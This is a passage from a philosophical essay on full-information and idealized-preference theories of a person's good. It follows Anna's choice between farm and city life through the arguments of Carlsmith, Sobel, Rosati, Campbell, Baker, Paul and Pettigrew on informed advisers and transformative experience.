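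Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists have explained the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the agent inside it forms its preferences. They imagine a customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact, and call the result SuperReasoner. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he has the same feelings as Joe, and the facts may not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, he may still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it. A cafeteria director who asked what SuperReasoner would choose might then find that the answer depended on where she had put the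 cake.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Like the man with the petrol, people who do this have chosen a bad means to something they want. Choosing between cake and fruit, or between two ways of life, isn't like that.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that economists can purify preferences without believing in an inner agent. They can appeal to *structural rationality*, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together. On this view, Joe's preferences ought to be consistent even if he has no inner self whose preferences already are.

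Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have consistent preferences, and still thinks that purification can fail. Imagine someone looking for a flat who cares about space, a short commute and being close to nature:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | short |
| D | medium | short | long |
| E | large | long | medium |

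She compares the flats two at a time and prefers the one that wins on more counts. D beats C on size and commute, and E beats D on size and nature. But C beats E on commute and nature, so her preferences are circular. To make them consistent she has to give up at least one of the three, and her attitudes may not determine which. Until she makes up her mind, Thoma argues, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her by her own standards, and an economist who picks one is likely to bring in his own values. Thoma notes that discussions of nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option.

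The visitor could easily make the same mistake. If Anna cares about music, her mother and working outdoors, and has never had to weigh them against each other, she may not yet have a "true" preference between the farm and the city. He would probably assume that she prefers the city, just as an elder would assume that she prefers the farm. Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner agent, would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people than by the preferences behind people's choices. He could support giving Anna a train fare without guessing how a perfect reasoner would use it.

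### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith's argument concerns everything a person has reason to value, including her own good. The theory he examines holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would favour it after a suitable idealization. This theory, which had been roughly his own best guess, explains how people can be wrong about what to value without requiring values that exist independently of anyone's attitudes.

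He begins with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. They could make Clippy much cleverer and then check the slot to confirm that its goal had stayed the same. But they don't need a cleverer Clippy to learn what it values, because they can already read that in the slot. People have no such slot, and their wants, habits and beliefs are tangled together. Idealization is supposed to turn this tangle into a coherent set of values. We therefore can't require it to leave a person's true values unchanged, because on this theory her true values are whatever the idealization produces.

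An idealized self may want very strange things. Nobody with an ordinary brain could hold all the relevant facts, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. The ideal world galaxy Joe shows him contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain what is good about it in terms Carlsmith would understand, but says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

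Carlsmith would, by stipulation, agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but this doesn't settle whether he should be persuaded now. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have turned into an alien who happens to have started out as Carlsmith. Carlsmith points out that we could also imagine giving a dog full information, and that few of us would let the resulting superintelligence decide what is best for the dog. It isn't obvious why people should be different.

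Railton's adviser seems better placed, since he must consider what he would want if he were back in the actual person's position. But he still decides by his own values, and galaxy Joe might sincerely advise Carlsmith to build the machines. Carlsmith therefore needs a way to tell which idealizations deserve his trust.

### Choosing a procedure without asking the person

Full information is the best candidate for a procedure for testing preferences that is right for everybody, whatever they think of it, because it would remove mistakes about means and leave no fact missing. But some people don't want the truth. If a man would rather keep certain illusions, it is unclear why a self who has lost them against his wishes should speak for him.

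Path dependence is a deeper problem, because Anna's final values may depend on the order of her experiences. If she spent a year on music and then a year nursing her mother, the nursing might feel like a prison, whereas if she nursed first, the music might seem frivolous. She has had both experiences either way, so more information won't remove the difference. Ten such experiences could come in 3,628,800 orders. Even if most of them produced the same values, the theorist would need a reason to prefer one order over another whenever two produced different values.

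Order can affect what people believe about ordinary facts too. Two juries might hear the same evidence in different orders and reach different verdicts. But the defendant either did it or didn't, so at least one jury is wrong. If informed preferences are what make a life good, no such fact can decide between two fully informed Annas. We could average their preferences, but then we would have to justify giving them equal weight.

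Even if order made no difference, Anna could have full information and still not know how to weigh her mother against music. People who doubt that we can work out what to want from facts alone should expect this. Theorists therefore add other requirements, such as a vivid imagination, a calm mood, or a good balance between general principles and judgments about particular cases. Some imagine many copies of a person debating and voting. Carlsmith asks why we should trust our calm judgments more than our heated ones, and which voting rules the copies should use. There may be good answers, but they depend on values that the theorist has to get from somewhere.

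### Letting the actual person choose

The most obvious source of standards for choosing a procedure is the person herself. If Anna trusts calm reflection more than anger, calm reflection is the right procedure for her. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition relies partly on this idea, since it uses the person's own standards to exclude arguments that "hack" her brain.

But Anna may be as divided about how to decide as she is about what to do. On Sundays she trusts prayer, and after an evening with Ruth she trusts experience. Asking her to use the best method is like asking a committee to vote on a voting system when its members disagree about how to vote. Anna's views about how to reflect are also only some of her attitudes, and it is unclear why they should have authority over her love of the farm. Watson raised a similar question about second-order desires.

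If Anna's present views fix the procedure, she also can't be wrong about it. Suppose she thinks the right way to settle any serious question is to ask the elders and then stop thinking about it. Her idealized self would do that and never learn anything about the city. We want to say that she wouldn't trust this procedure if she knew more. She might come to doubt it if following it meant giving up singing. People sometimes reject a way of deciding because of where it leads, and on this theory they can't be right to do so.

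### Letting the idealized person choose

We can't settle how to idealize Anna by asking which procedure her idealized self would choose, because we would first have to choose a procedure for idealizing her.

A theorist could try to break the circle by accepting any procedure that the person it produces would approve of. Carlsmith thinks this kind of self-ratification is far too easy to achieve. Anna might well recommend sermons and silence after a year of them, but she might also recommend museums and concerts after a year of those. Beth, the philosopher in Mele's story, approves of the values that her brainwashers gave her, and could easily be grateful for the brainwashing. Someone who could make a person love paperclips could probably also make her believe that the treatment had enlightened her.

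Self-ratification rules out some procedures. In one of the endings described earlier, Anna came home from the city and wished nobody had taken her there, so the tour failed the test. But a procedure that people regret may only have changed them less thoroughly than one they are grateful for.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. We could define Anna's values as whatever ten copies of her would agree on after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. Carlsmith wonders why we should stop there, when a hundred copies with a billion years might find a mistake the ten missed. Someone making a real decision can stop when more thought isn't worth the trouble, but a theorist who wants the result to *define* what is valuable needs a better reason for stopping at a particular point.

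### Convergence and small steps

Perhaps the choice of procedure matters less than this suggests, because different procedures might lead to much the same values if people followed them for long enough. Nobody has shown whether they would.

Partial agreement might also be enough. We can tell that some men are bald without knowing how many hairs a man has to lose. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else. The informed Annas would probably all want clean water from the well, but they are much more likely to disagree about the visitor's question, which is whether she should live on the farm.

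Some people conclude that they should defer to idealization anyway, since they will have found the right answer if the procedures converge and lost nothing if they don't. Lukas Gloor, who writes on moral anti-realism, replied to Carlsmith that this is reasonable only for people whose values are still unformed. Someone with firm convictions may give up what she cares about for the result of a fairly arbitrary process. Anna therefore has much more to lose if she already knows what she loves than if she has never made up her mind.

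The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a more cautious method in his reply to Carlsmith. A person can start with a small improvement that she clearly trusts and let the slightly improved self decide on the next one, so she never has to hand her life over to a vastly more intelligent stranger. Anna might begin by getting a good night's sleep and finding someone to look after her mother for a week. The rested Anna could decide whether to spend that week with Ruth's old colleagues in the city, and the Anna who came back could decide whether to go again.

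Christiano thinks this works best for the first few steps, which deal with obvious problems such as danger or exhaustion. After that, it is again hard to say which idealization is best. Even the early steps can favour one side of a divided person over another, as a week among musicians would strengthen Anna's love of music more than her love of the farm. And even if each Anna approved of the next, the first might be horrified by the twentieth. The first Anna could keep a veto, but then she might block a change that she would have been right to make.

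### Choosing one's advisers

Carlsmith concludes that we should stop looking for the one idealized self whose values we are bound to accept. He thinks a person's values aren't completely settled in advance and that she partly creates them by choosing. A friend of his was upset by the thought that the friend's own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that his friend would be free to reject that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is just another fact about him, and he has to decide what to do about it.

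Imagined selves can still be useful. Carlsmith sometimes pictures a ghost of himself who can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. He trusts the ghost partly because it is no cleverer than he is. If it built a civilization and grew steadily stranger, he would want to know what it found but would feel less and less inclined to obey it. He treats such selves as advisers and decides for himself how much weight to give their advice.

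Carlsmith admits he hasn't worked out how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. Some arbitrariness may be unavoidable, since people have to start from instincts and tastes they didn't choose. A more troubling objection is that nobody chooses their advisers from a neutral position. If the elders taught Anna that doubt is a kind of sickness, she will probably ignore any imagined self who has doubts. The elders will have helped shape the person making the choice, even if that choice is an act of self-creation.

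Even so, the view lets Anna stop worrying that an all-knowing version of herself has already settled the question and that she is failing to guess the answer. She might ask Ruth what she misses, and imagine herself after a month in the city and again at seventy on the farm. She can listen to any of these imagined selves who seems wise to her and disregard any who seems to have become a snob. She can still be wrong about whether her mother would cope without her, or about how lonely a rented room would be.

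The visitor can no longer claim that the real Anna is on his side. He can tell her what he loves about the city and why he thinks she would love it too, but he speaks only for himself. His one remaining good argument for offering her the tour is that Anna can't take advice from people she has never met and can't easily imagine the woman she might become in a place she has never seen.

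## Whether someone who knows everything can judge a simple life

Anna can't easily imagine the woman she would become in the city, and her informed self may have just as much trouble imagining Anna. The informed self knows the city, the string quartets and every other life Anna could lead. To judge the farm fairly, she has to grasp what it is like to sit in that kitchen and know nothing of them. If she can't, her preference is a poor guide to Anna's good.

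### What not knowing adds to a life

In winter Anna's family sings after supper, and to Anna this is what music is. Ruth sings the same hymns at the same table, but she has heard cathedral choirs and notices that the tenors are flat. She may love the singing more than Anna does, since she gave up a lot to be there. Still, she experiences the evening differently from Anna, and trying harder wouldn't change that.

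This can matter even if Anna believes nothing false about the city. She could still live as she does partly because she never compares her life with the alternatives. She doesn't lie awake wondering what else she might have done with the day. It is hard to see how a judge who compares everything could tell what not comparing is worth.

Levine, a scholar of civic life, writes about the Amish, who prefer their children to leave school in late childhood. He thinks this leaves the children without the skills and experience to take up many other ways of life, and he is unimpressed by the reply that those who leave can find work as farm hands. But he also thinks that children brought up with the greatest possible freedom of choice "cannot become Amish". Adults can join a community like Anna's, as Ruth did, so his claim is too strong if it is about membership. It is more believable if it is about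 what the life is like for someone who has never seriously considered another.

Knowing everything may therefore rule out knowing what Anna's life is like. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, mentions a familiar version of this objection, that a fully informed person could not know what it is like to be surprised. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* raises a related problem for the economist John Harsanyi, who compared lives by having a spectator imagine herself in each person's place. The spectator couldn't take on some attributes without changing who she is. Never having heard of a cello seems to be such an attribute for a spectator who has heard of everything.

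### Sobel's argument

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that difficulties of this kind make the full-information approach unworkable. He had in mind consequentialists, who judge actions by how good their results are. They first have to say how good each person's life is, and then how to combine those values into a total. Critics had mostly attacked the second step, but Sobel thought the first was at least as doubtful. He considered how an informed self might get to know the lives she has to rank.

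The informed Anna might rely on a complete and accurate account of life on the farm. She would learn that the singing made Anna happy, that her breathing slowed and that she thought of her grandmother. Sobel holds that one can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. Similarly, L. A. Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* holds that nobody can know what being a vampire is like before becoming one. A reader who had never been happy in Anna's way would know that she was happy, but would have only a faint idea of what Anna stood to lose.

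So the informed self should live the lives one after another. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, explains why this doesn't work if she remembers them. Suppose that President Kennedy's assassination occurs in several of a man's possible lives. The news will shock him the first time he lives through 1963. In the later lives he knows it is coming, so he can't experience it as the person leading that life would. Anna's memories would change much more than her reaction to the news. If she lives in the city first, she comes to the farm as Ruth did. If she lives on the farm first, she experiences it properly, but then she goes through a city childhood with memories of barley and hymns that a city child wouldn't have. Only one life can come first, so the method can get at most one of them right.

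The remaining possibility is that she forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. Campbell compares this to a series of dreams, each of which seems real while it lasts and stays vivid when the dreamer wakes. This is much fairer to life on the farm, because for one stretch the informed self lives Anna's life with no memory of city life to compare it with.

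But she still has to judge the two lives when she wakes. She remembers the singing and how it filled the evening. She remembers playing Brahms, and the contempt she felt, as a cellist, for flat tenors. Anna thought nothing could be better than those evenings, while the cellist thought life without the cello would be hardly bearable. Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life, from a point of view very different from the one in which she lived it, may be so unlike living it that she can no longer assess it properly. Her verdict on waking comes from a point of view that neither woman ever had, and we need some reason to trust it more than theirs.

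Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, summarize what Sobel calls the problem of too many voices. An informed self's outlook changes over time, as anyone's does, so the informed Anna may recommend the farm on Monday and the city the following spring. It is hard to justify either picking one of these views or averaging them, as it is with the informed Annas whose experiences came in different orders.

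Sobel had two further worries, which are less convincing. One is that the process might drive the judge insane. We could require a sane judge, but perhaps anyone enough like Anna to speak for her would go insane, and then nobody would qualify. The other is that the judge, having experienced much better lives, might think Anna better off dead. People might feel this way about their own lives if they foresaw severe brain damage, because they would be thinking of how much they would lose. Such a comparison would make the judge especially unfair to simple lives, which are the furthest from what she has grown used to.

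In the discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky suggests that this last worry comes from a known human tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, typically by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge's life scores 100 and Anna's scores 60. If the judge counts losses double, the 40-point drop to Anna's life looks like a loss of 80, although a life that scores 60 may well be good. Yudkowsky thinks that a properly constructed judge would value outcomes directly and wouldn't make this mistake. Another participant replies that the obvious advice would be to raise Anna to the judge's level, since killing her would be pointless. That is kinder to Anna, but it would also end her simple life.

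### A judge who is too unlike Anna

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that Anna might have no reason to care what such a judge wanted for her. In a review, Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if she herself has none, she may not care what that informed self wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it.

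In the same way, the informed Anna would need an ear and feelings that Anna has never developed to appreciate the cellist's life. Anna may reasonably say that the informed Anna's longing for a concert hall has nothing to do with her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives the underlying idea that we should not judge how well a person's life goes by ends completely alien to her own.

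Rosati herself is unsure how far the argument goes. According to Shemmer, she accepts that we can defer to an informed self who is hardly the same person, as long as that self addresses the concerns that made us look for a wider view. If Anna worried that she would regret staying, her informed self would be able to answer that worry. But Anna is content and has no such worry. It was the visitor who went looking for a wider view, and settling his doubts doesn't give a judge any authority over her.

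Rosati's second argument is that a fully informed judge may be impossible. Comparing two flavours of ice cream is easy because the person tasting them keeps the same tastes throughout. Comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because each takes a different sort of person to appreciate it. A judge who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks this shows only that such a judge is very hard to imagine. The example of a good novelist gives this reply some support, since she can write a miser and a saint from within and still know which she would rather be. But her preference comes from her own limited character, which the informed self is supposed to have outgrown.

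Beaulieu (1997) replies to another of Rosati's objections, that full-information theories identify a person with her present motives and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to become. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Anna wants to be braver, a braver self can speak for something she already cares about. This gives some informed selves a claim on her, but it does little to support the cellist's, because Anna has no ideal of becoming a musician.

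In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) attacks the assumption that the facts alone would produce one definite set of desires. The same facts move a person differently depending on how they are represented. Someone might tell Anna that in the city she would be free of her mother's demands, or that her mother would eat supper alone. Both could be true of the same evening. Brandt wanted the information to be as vivid as possible, but either description can be vivid. Giving Anna both doesn't solve the problem, since we would still have to decide how long she should dwell on each.

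Representation may also favour some kinds of life over others. A ten-minute film can make a city look wonderful, but it will make Anna's farm look uneventful, because much of what she loves about the farm is that the same things happen every year among the same people. A film might have to last as long as the life to show this adequately.

In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Don Loeb largely agreed with Sobel but put more weight on human limits. One problem he raised is that a person would need many lifetimes to learn enough. If Anna had only 1,000 possible lives of 70 years each, living through them all would take 70,000 years. Brandt had avoided such demands by using only the information available in the person's own day. Loeb objected that a person's good would then depend implausibly on the state of science. Before anyone knew about germs, drinking from Anna's bad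 well would have passed Brandt's test, even though it would have made her just as ill.

A defender of the test could give the informed self a better brain, since the test doesn't require her to be humanly possible. That would answer Loeb's objection, but it would make the judge something like Carlsmith's galaxy Joe, which makes Rosati's question more pressing.

### Asking less of the judge

Defenders can also ask less of the informed Anna. Most adults can tell whether they had a happy childhood, although what delighted them at six would bore them now. Their memories are unreliable, and they can't get back into the state of mind in which a cardboard box was a ship, but they still know that playing in the box was better than going to the dentist. If the informed Anna could judge life on the farm as well as adults judge their childhoods, she would know a good deal about it.

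Campbell develops this idea into a procedure. His judge lives and forgets each life, then compares them two at a time and asks only which felt better to live. A life scores 2 points for a win, 1 if the two are too close to call, and 0 for a loss. Suppose the farm and the market town are too close to call, and so are the town and the city, but the farm clearly felt better than the city. The farm then scores 3, the town 2 and the city 1, so the judge can rank the lives without making precise comparisons.

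Campbell thinks we can make such comparisons even between very different experiences. A good Thai meal and a game of catch with one's son may seem impossible to compare, but if we make the meal worse by adding a hair, a rude waiter and too much spice, at some point the game is plainly better. He thinks two experiences that we can't rank are just close in value.

This answers a different question from Sobel's. Campbell's judge ranks lives by how satisfying they felt from within, not by which one she would want for herself. The most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and she might be horrified to learn it. For a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, the farm can rank high under this procedure, because Anna's evenings are judged by how satisfying they felt at the time. But the full-information view was supposed to let people care about other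 things, such as truth or achievement, and Campbell's procedure leaves those out. He also concedes that if there were no fact about how satisfying each life is, his judges might disagree as Sobel's do, and he knows of no adequate solution to that problem.

Others deny that the judge needs to live the lives, since having lived a life can distort a person's judgment of it. Yudkowsky points out that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a marvellous idea. He wants his informed self to know this without treating it as a reason to give him heroin. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 thesis on desire theories, argues that a judge could assess a life perfectly from facts stated in words, because knowing what something is like isn't the same as evaluating it.

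They are right that living a life doesn't guarantee a fair verdict on it. But their reply suits some theories better than others. If Anna's good depends on how many of her desires she satisfies, someone who has never lived as she does could still count them. On the full-information view, however, the judge's own preference has to respond to what the life is like. A surgeon who had never felt pain could learn which of two operations hurts more, and might still care less about the difference than her patients do. The visitor could also misuse the heroin example by saying that Anna's contentment only shows the farm's hold on her, as the addict's delight shows the drug's hold on him. He would need to show that the two cases are alike, and it isn't enough that both people like what they have.

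A more modest information condition avoids many of these difficulties. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the judge knows everything about her options. The judge might instead know everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself speaks of ordinary good conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. Murphy, who defends the simple theory of desire, grants that a weaker condition might escape Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms. Anna could learn that the well is making her ill, that her cousin would look after her mother, and what wages and rents are in the city without becoming a different person, so nobody would have to ask whether the answer was hers.

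The drawback is that Anna would learn very little about what she is missing. Philosophers turned to informed desires partly because some people lack the relevant experience, such as those who have never tasted pineapple, and a calm talk about rents would not give Anna the experience of living in the city. If we add a concert, and then a season of concerts, she gets a better idea of the city but a worse sense of what the singing was like before she had heard anything else. Defenders of the modest condition have to decide how much experience to add, and whatever they choose, she will lack part of the knowledge or part of the innocence.

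Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a way to have both, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, form a parliament that votes and makes bargains. No single version has to live every life, so none has to forget anything, and voting combines their views. Muehlhauser and crazy88 offer this as a method for finding out roughly what a person values. Such a method can tolerate some error, but they think a definition of what is good for her would have to give a clear answer in every case. That may be too strict, since a definition can reasonably be vague where its subject is vague, and there may be no precise truth about which of two good lives is better.

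The parliament has its own difficulties, some of which its proposers admit. No member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge what the others have. If most of Anna's possible lives would drive her mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad. The Anna who stayed on the farm presents another difficulty. If she votes without listening to the debate, she knows only her own side. If she listens to the cellist, the parliament no longer has a member who has never heard of a cello.

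### Whether an all-knowing person could decide anything

Baker argues that even if an all-knowing person understood every life perfectly, she couldn't rationally make up her mind. To deliberate about whether to stay, Anna has to regard the matter as open. She can predict what she will do on the basis of her own decision, and that causes no trouble. But an omniscient Anna would also know what she was going to do from the state of her brain and the laws of nature, whatever she had or hadn't decided. The argument has three premises:

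1. If someone is certain that she will do something, on grounds other than her own deliberation, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
3. An omniscient agent is certain, on such grounds, about everything that she will do.

It follows that nobody could be both omniscient and perfectly rational. According to the first premise, if Anna *will* stay, then she *must*. Baker agrees that this inference is normally a mistake, but argues that it wouldn't be one for an omniscient person. Let *p* stand for "the informed Anna stays", and let □*p* mean that, from now on, nothing in her power could make *p* false. If *p* is true, she is certain of it. She can't give up that certainty, since no new evidence could rationally shake it and people can't change their beliefs at will. A rational person can't decide to leave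 while she is certain that she will stay. Since Anna could leave only by deciding to, leaving is not in her power. Therefore, if *p* is true, so is □*p*, and the omniscient Anna has to think about her own future as a fatalist would.

A fully informed person might try to set some of her knowledge aside when judging a simple life, as a teacher ignores what she knows of her students' taste in music when she marks their essays. Baker replies that the teacher does this because musical taste has no bearing on the right mark. But if the right choice is defined as whatever a fully informed person would choose, no independent standard makes any of that person's knowledge irrelevant.

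Baker argues that turning the informed self into an adviser doesn't help either. The adviser has to know what Anna would do in every possible situation, including one in which Anna becomes fully informed. Since the adviser *is* Anna fully informed, she would learn what she herself is going to do. We could keep this fact from her, but sometimes her advice depends on it. Baker imagines that the only way to defeat an army of demons is to drink a potion that makes one ideally informed and rational. An adviser who didn't know whether the improved person would fight the demons or join them could not advise anyone whether to drink it.

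We could settle for an almost perfect judge. She might not know what she will do in the future, might be unable to revise her desires by reflecting on them, or might have to ignore what she knows in order to deliberate. These three kinds of judge could give Anna different advice, and Baker sees no principled way to decide which is closest to perfect.

Baker directs this argument at theories that explain every reason for action by the choices of an ideal agent. He leaves open whether it also works against theories of a person's good such as Railton's. Those theories may be able to appeal to other reasons for setting some of the judge's knowledge aside. They can also rely on what the informed Anna *prefers* without requiring her to decide anything, since people can prefer that the rain stop even when they are certain it won't. Baker could answer that if her preferences have to come from critical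 reflection, that reflection is itself a kind of deliberation. A theory like Brandt's, which tests only whether desires would survive exposure to the facts, might still avoid the objection, but it would then be harder to say why the effect of the facts counts as an improvement. Baker's argument therefore threatens the full-information test less than Sobel's does. It matters most for the tour, which resembles a very weak dose of the potion.

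### Choosing the farm for oneself and choosing it for Anna

One test is whether the informed Anna would choose the farm for herself, knowing what she knows. Another is whether, as an adviser, she would choose it for the actual Anna, who lacks that knowledge. These are choices between different lives, so Anna's way of living could pass one test and fail the other.

If the informed Anna chose the farm for herself, she would arrive with all her memories of the city, so her life there would be much more like Ruth's than like the actual Anna's. Someone who has seen everything else can still want such a life for its work, its quiet and its neighbours, so a life that is simple only in these ways can pass the test. The actual Anna's life can't pass, because it isn't one of the options open to the informed Anna.

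We could give the informed self the option of Anna's life by offering her a drug that would erase everything she knows and put her back in the kitchen. She might well refuse, because she would lose the friends she made in her other lives, the music, and everything she had come to understand. But Anna has none of these things to lose. The refusal would show that losing so much is terrible, not that someone who never had it lives badly. Few adults would agree to become six years old again, but they don't conclude from this that six-year-olds have bad lives.

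Parents can also want a six-year-old to have the life of a six-year-old, and judge quite well what would make it a good one. Railton's adviser is in the same position, so a life that depends on innocence can pass the test. The adviser doesn't have to be innocent or wish to be. She needs some idea of what life on the farm is like for Anna, but a rough one may be enough, as it is when we judge childhoods. The comparison is imperfect, because parents choose for children who will grow up and choose for themselves, while the adviser may be recommending that a grown woman never learn what she is missing.

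The adviser also needs some standard other than her own tastes. Shemmer considers an informed man who has learned to love expensive wine. He wouldn't want his actual self to buy it, because his actual self would enjoy it too little to justify the price. This is sensible advice, and the informed Anna could use the same reasoning to recommend the farm over the concert hall. But relying on a separate standard makes the theory circular, just as requiring a kind adviser did. Anna's life can pass the test fairly easily if we already have some idea of what makes a life good for the person living it. If we have to get that idea from the adviser's preference, the result depends on how well she remembers being Anna and on which of her lives has influenced her most.

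The second test may also be too easy to pass. Campbell describes Jackie, who doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years, and so thinks her life could not go better. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and judges that woman's life pitiable. An adviser might still want Jackie never to find out. If she did find out, she might decide that her life was better than the woman's in the film, because of her friends and her work, but she would hardly thank anyone for keeping the truth from her.

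Anna's ignorance of the cello is different from Jackie's ignorance of the affair. Jackie already cares whether her husband is faithful, and says so when she leaves the cinema. Nothing Anna cares about now depends on whether cellos exist, and she would begin to mind only after hearing one had changed what she wants. But suppose that her brother left for the city ten years ago and has written to her every month, and that the elders have burned the letters. Anna already cares about her brother. An adviser who recommended that she never hear of the letters, because her evenings are so peaceful, would be protecting her contentment by hiding something she already has every reason to want to know.

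## Whether the earlier or the later self should judge a change of values

Suppose someone gives Anna her brother's letters, and she goes to the city to find him. After some years there, she may love things she doesn't care about today and may find life on the farm limited. Her earlier self would call this change a loss, and her later self would call it a gain. Sidgwick let present desires decide such cases because people can sink into bad habits and never regret it, but people can also outgrow a limited outlook without regret.

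### Becoming a vampire

In *Becoming a Vampire*, L. A. Paul imagines someone who is offered a single chance to become a vampire forever, through one painless bite. All her friends have already accepted, and they drink only the blood of cows and chickens. They say they would never go back, but they can't explain to a human what is so wonderful about being a vampire.

Paul thinks nobody can make this choice in the natural way, by imagining each life and picking the one they would rather live, because a human can't imagine a vampire's life well enough. The friends' enthusiasm is less helpful than it seems, since they now have the preferences of vampires, and the bite itself may have made them enthusiastic.

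Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Tasting the fruit durian is usually only epistemically transformative. Becoming a vampire is both, and so is falling in love for the first time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Paul's own examples include having a first child and getting a cochlear implant after a lifetime in the Deaf community. Anna's move to the city would probably be transformative in both ways too.

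Paul advises people to choose according to whether they want to discover who they will become. Anna can answer that question today, which is an advantage. But if she is content and not curious, the advice gives her no reason to leave and doesn't help the visitor.

Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, replies that Paul asks the chooser to know too much. Someone who has never been mauled by a shark can sensibly prefer not to be. For all she knows she might find it ecstatic, but nobody takes that possibility seriously. People considering having children also know a good deal about the cost, the work and how most parents feel. Paul worries that choosing on such evidence, without imagining the life from within, would be inauthentic. Friedman doesn't see why, since acting on a strong desire for a child seems authentic enough, however the woman came by it.

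Friedman's reply makes Anna's ignorance look less serious, since she can learn a lot from Ruth and from her brother's letters, but it doesn't address the change in her values. Even if Anna knew for certain that she would come to love the city, she would still have to decide how much weight to give that love, since she doesn't want to become the woman who would feel it.

### Four scores

Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Anna would keep her present values if she stayed on the farm, and would acquire new ones in the city. Each set of values gives both lives a score out of ten:

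| | Farm | City |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's present values | 7 | 3 |
| The values she would acquire in the city | 2 | 9 |

Anna should stay according to her present values (7 against 3) and leave according to the new ones (9 against 2). We could also judge each life by the values of whoever would live it. We would then compare the 7 in the top row with the 9 in the bottom row, and Anna should leave. If we require both sets of values to agree, we get no verdict.

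Comparing the 7 with the 9 assumes that both scores are on the same scale. Living in the city might lead Anna to give higher scores to everything she likes, so that her 9 would express no more satisfaction than a 6 does now. On her present scale, the farm would then score higher, by 7 to 6. Comparing the 7 with the 3 doesn't raise this problem, because Anna gives both scores at the same time.

### As judged by themselves

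Thaler and Sunstein hold that a good nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) describes people's judgments as a good but imperfect test of their welfare, and asks whether their judgment before the nudge or after it should count. The choice matters little when the nudge is towards salad, but the verdict in Anna's case depends on it.

Under Thaler and Sunstein's original test, people judge a change in their values afterwards. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a man who loves his life with his friends and his work at a club for disabled adults, and is firmly opposed to adopting a child. The government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He adopts and comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad. The campaign therefore passes the test, as would the visitor's forged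 letter, since Anna later came to be glad of it.

Being glad afterwards is also a poor guide to one's own choices. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but is carrying a virus. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, but a child conceived in three months would be safe. If she goes ahead now, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

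Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the standard is indeterminate for transformative choices, because people may be happy with whatever they choose. Anna will approve of her choice whether she stays or leaves. Paul and Sunstein think that looking directly at welfare might settle the choice, but they see serious questions about whether we can compare such different goods. For Anna, that means asking again whether her 9 is really higher than her 7.

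We could ask people both before and after their values change. That would rule out the adoption campaign, since the man was against it at the start. But both selves can agree on a choice that makes things much worse. Pettigrew's example is a man who slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying childless, scoring them at 128 and 120. Becoming a parent would make him value life less in general, so that he would then score being a parent at 12 and being childless at 8. He prefers parenthood both times, so the nudge passes the test, even though it takes him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12.

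### A standard that stays still

Bykvist (2010), in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?*, starts with a man who will wish he were single if he marries, and wish he were married if he stays single. Anna is luckier, since she would prefer whichever life she had. In both cases the preferences depend on what the person does, so it seems we can't use them to settle which life is better.

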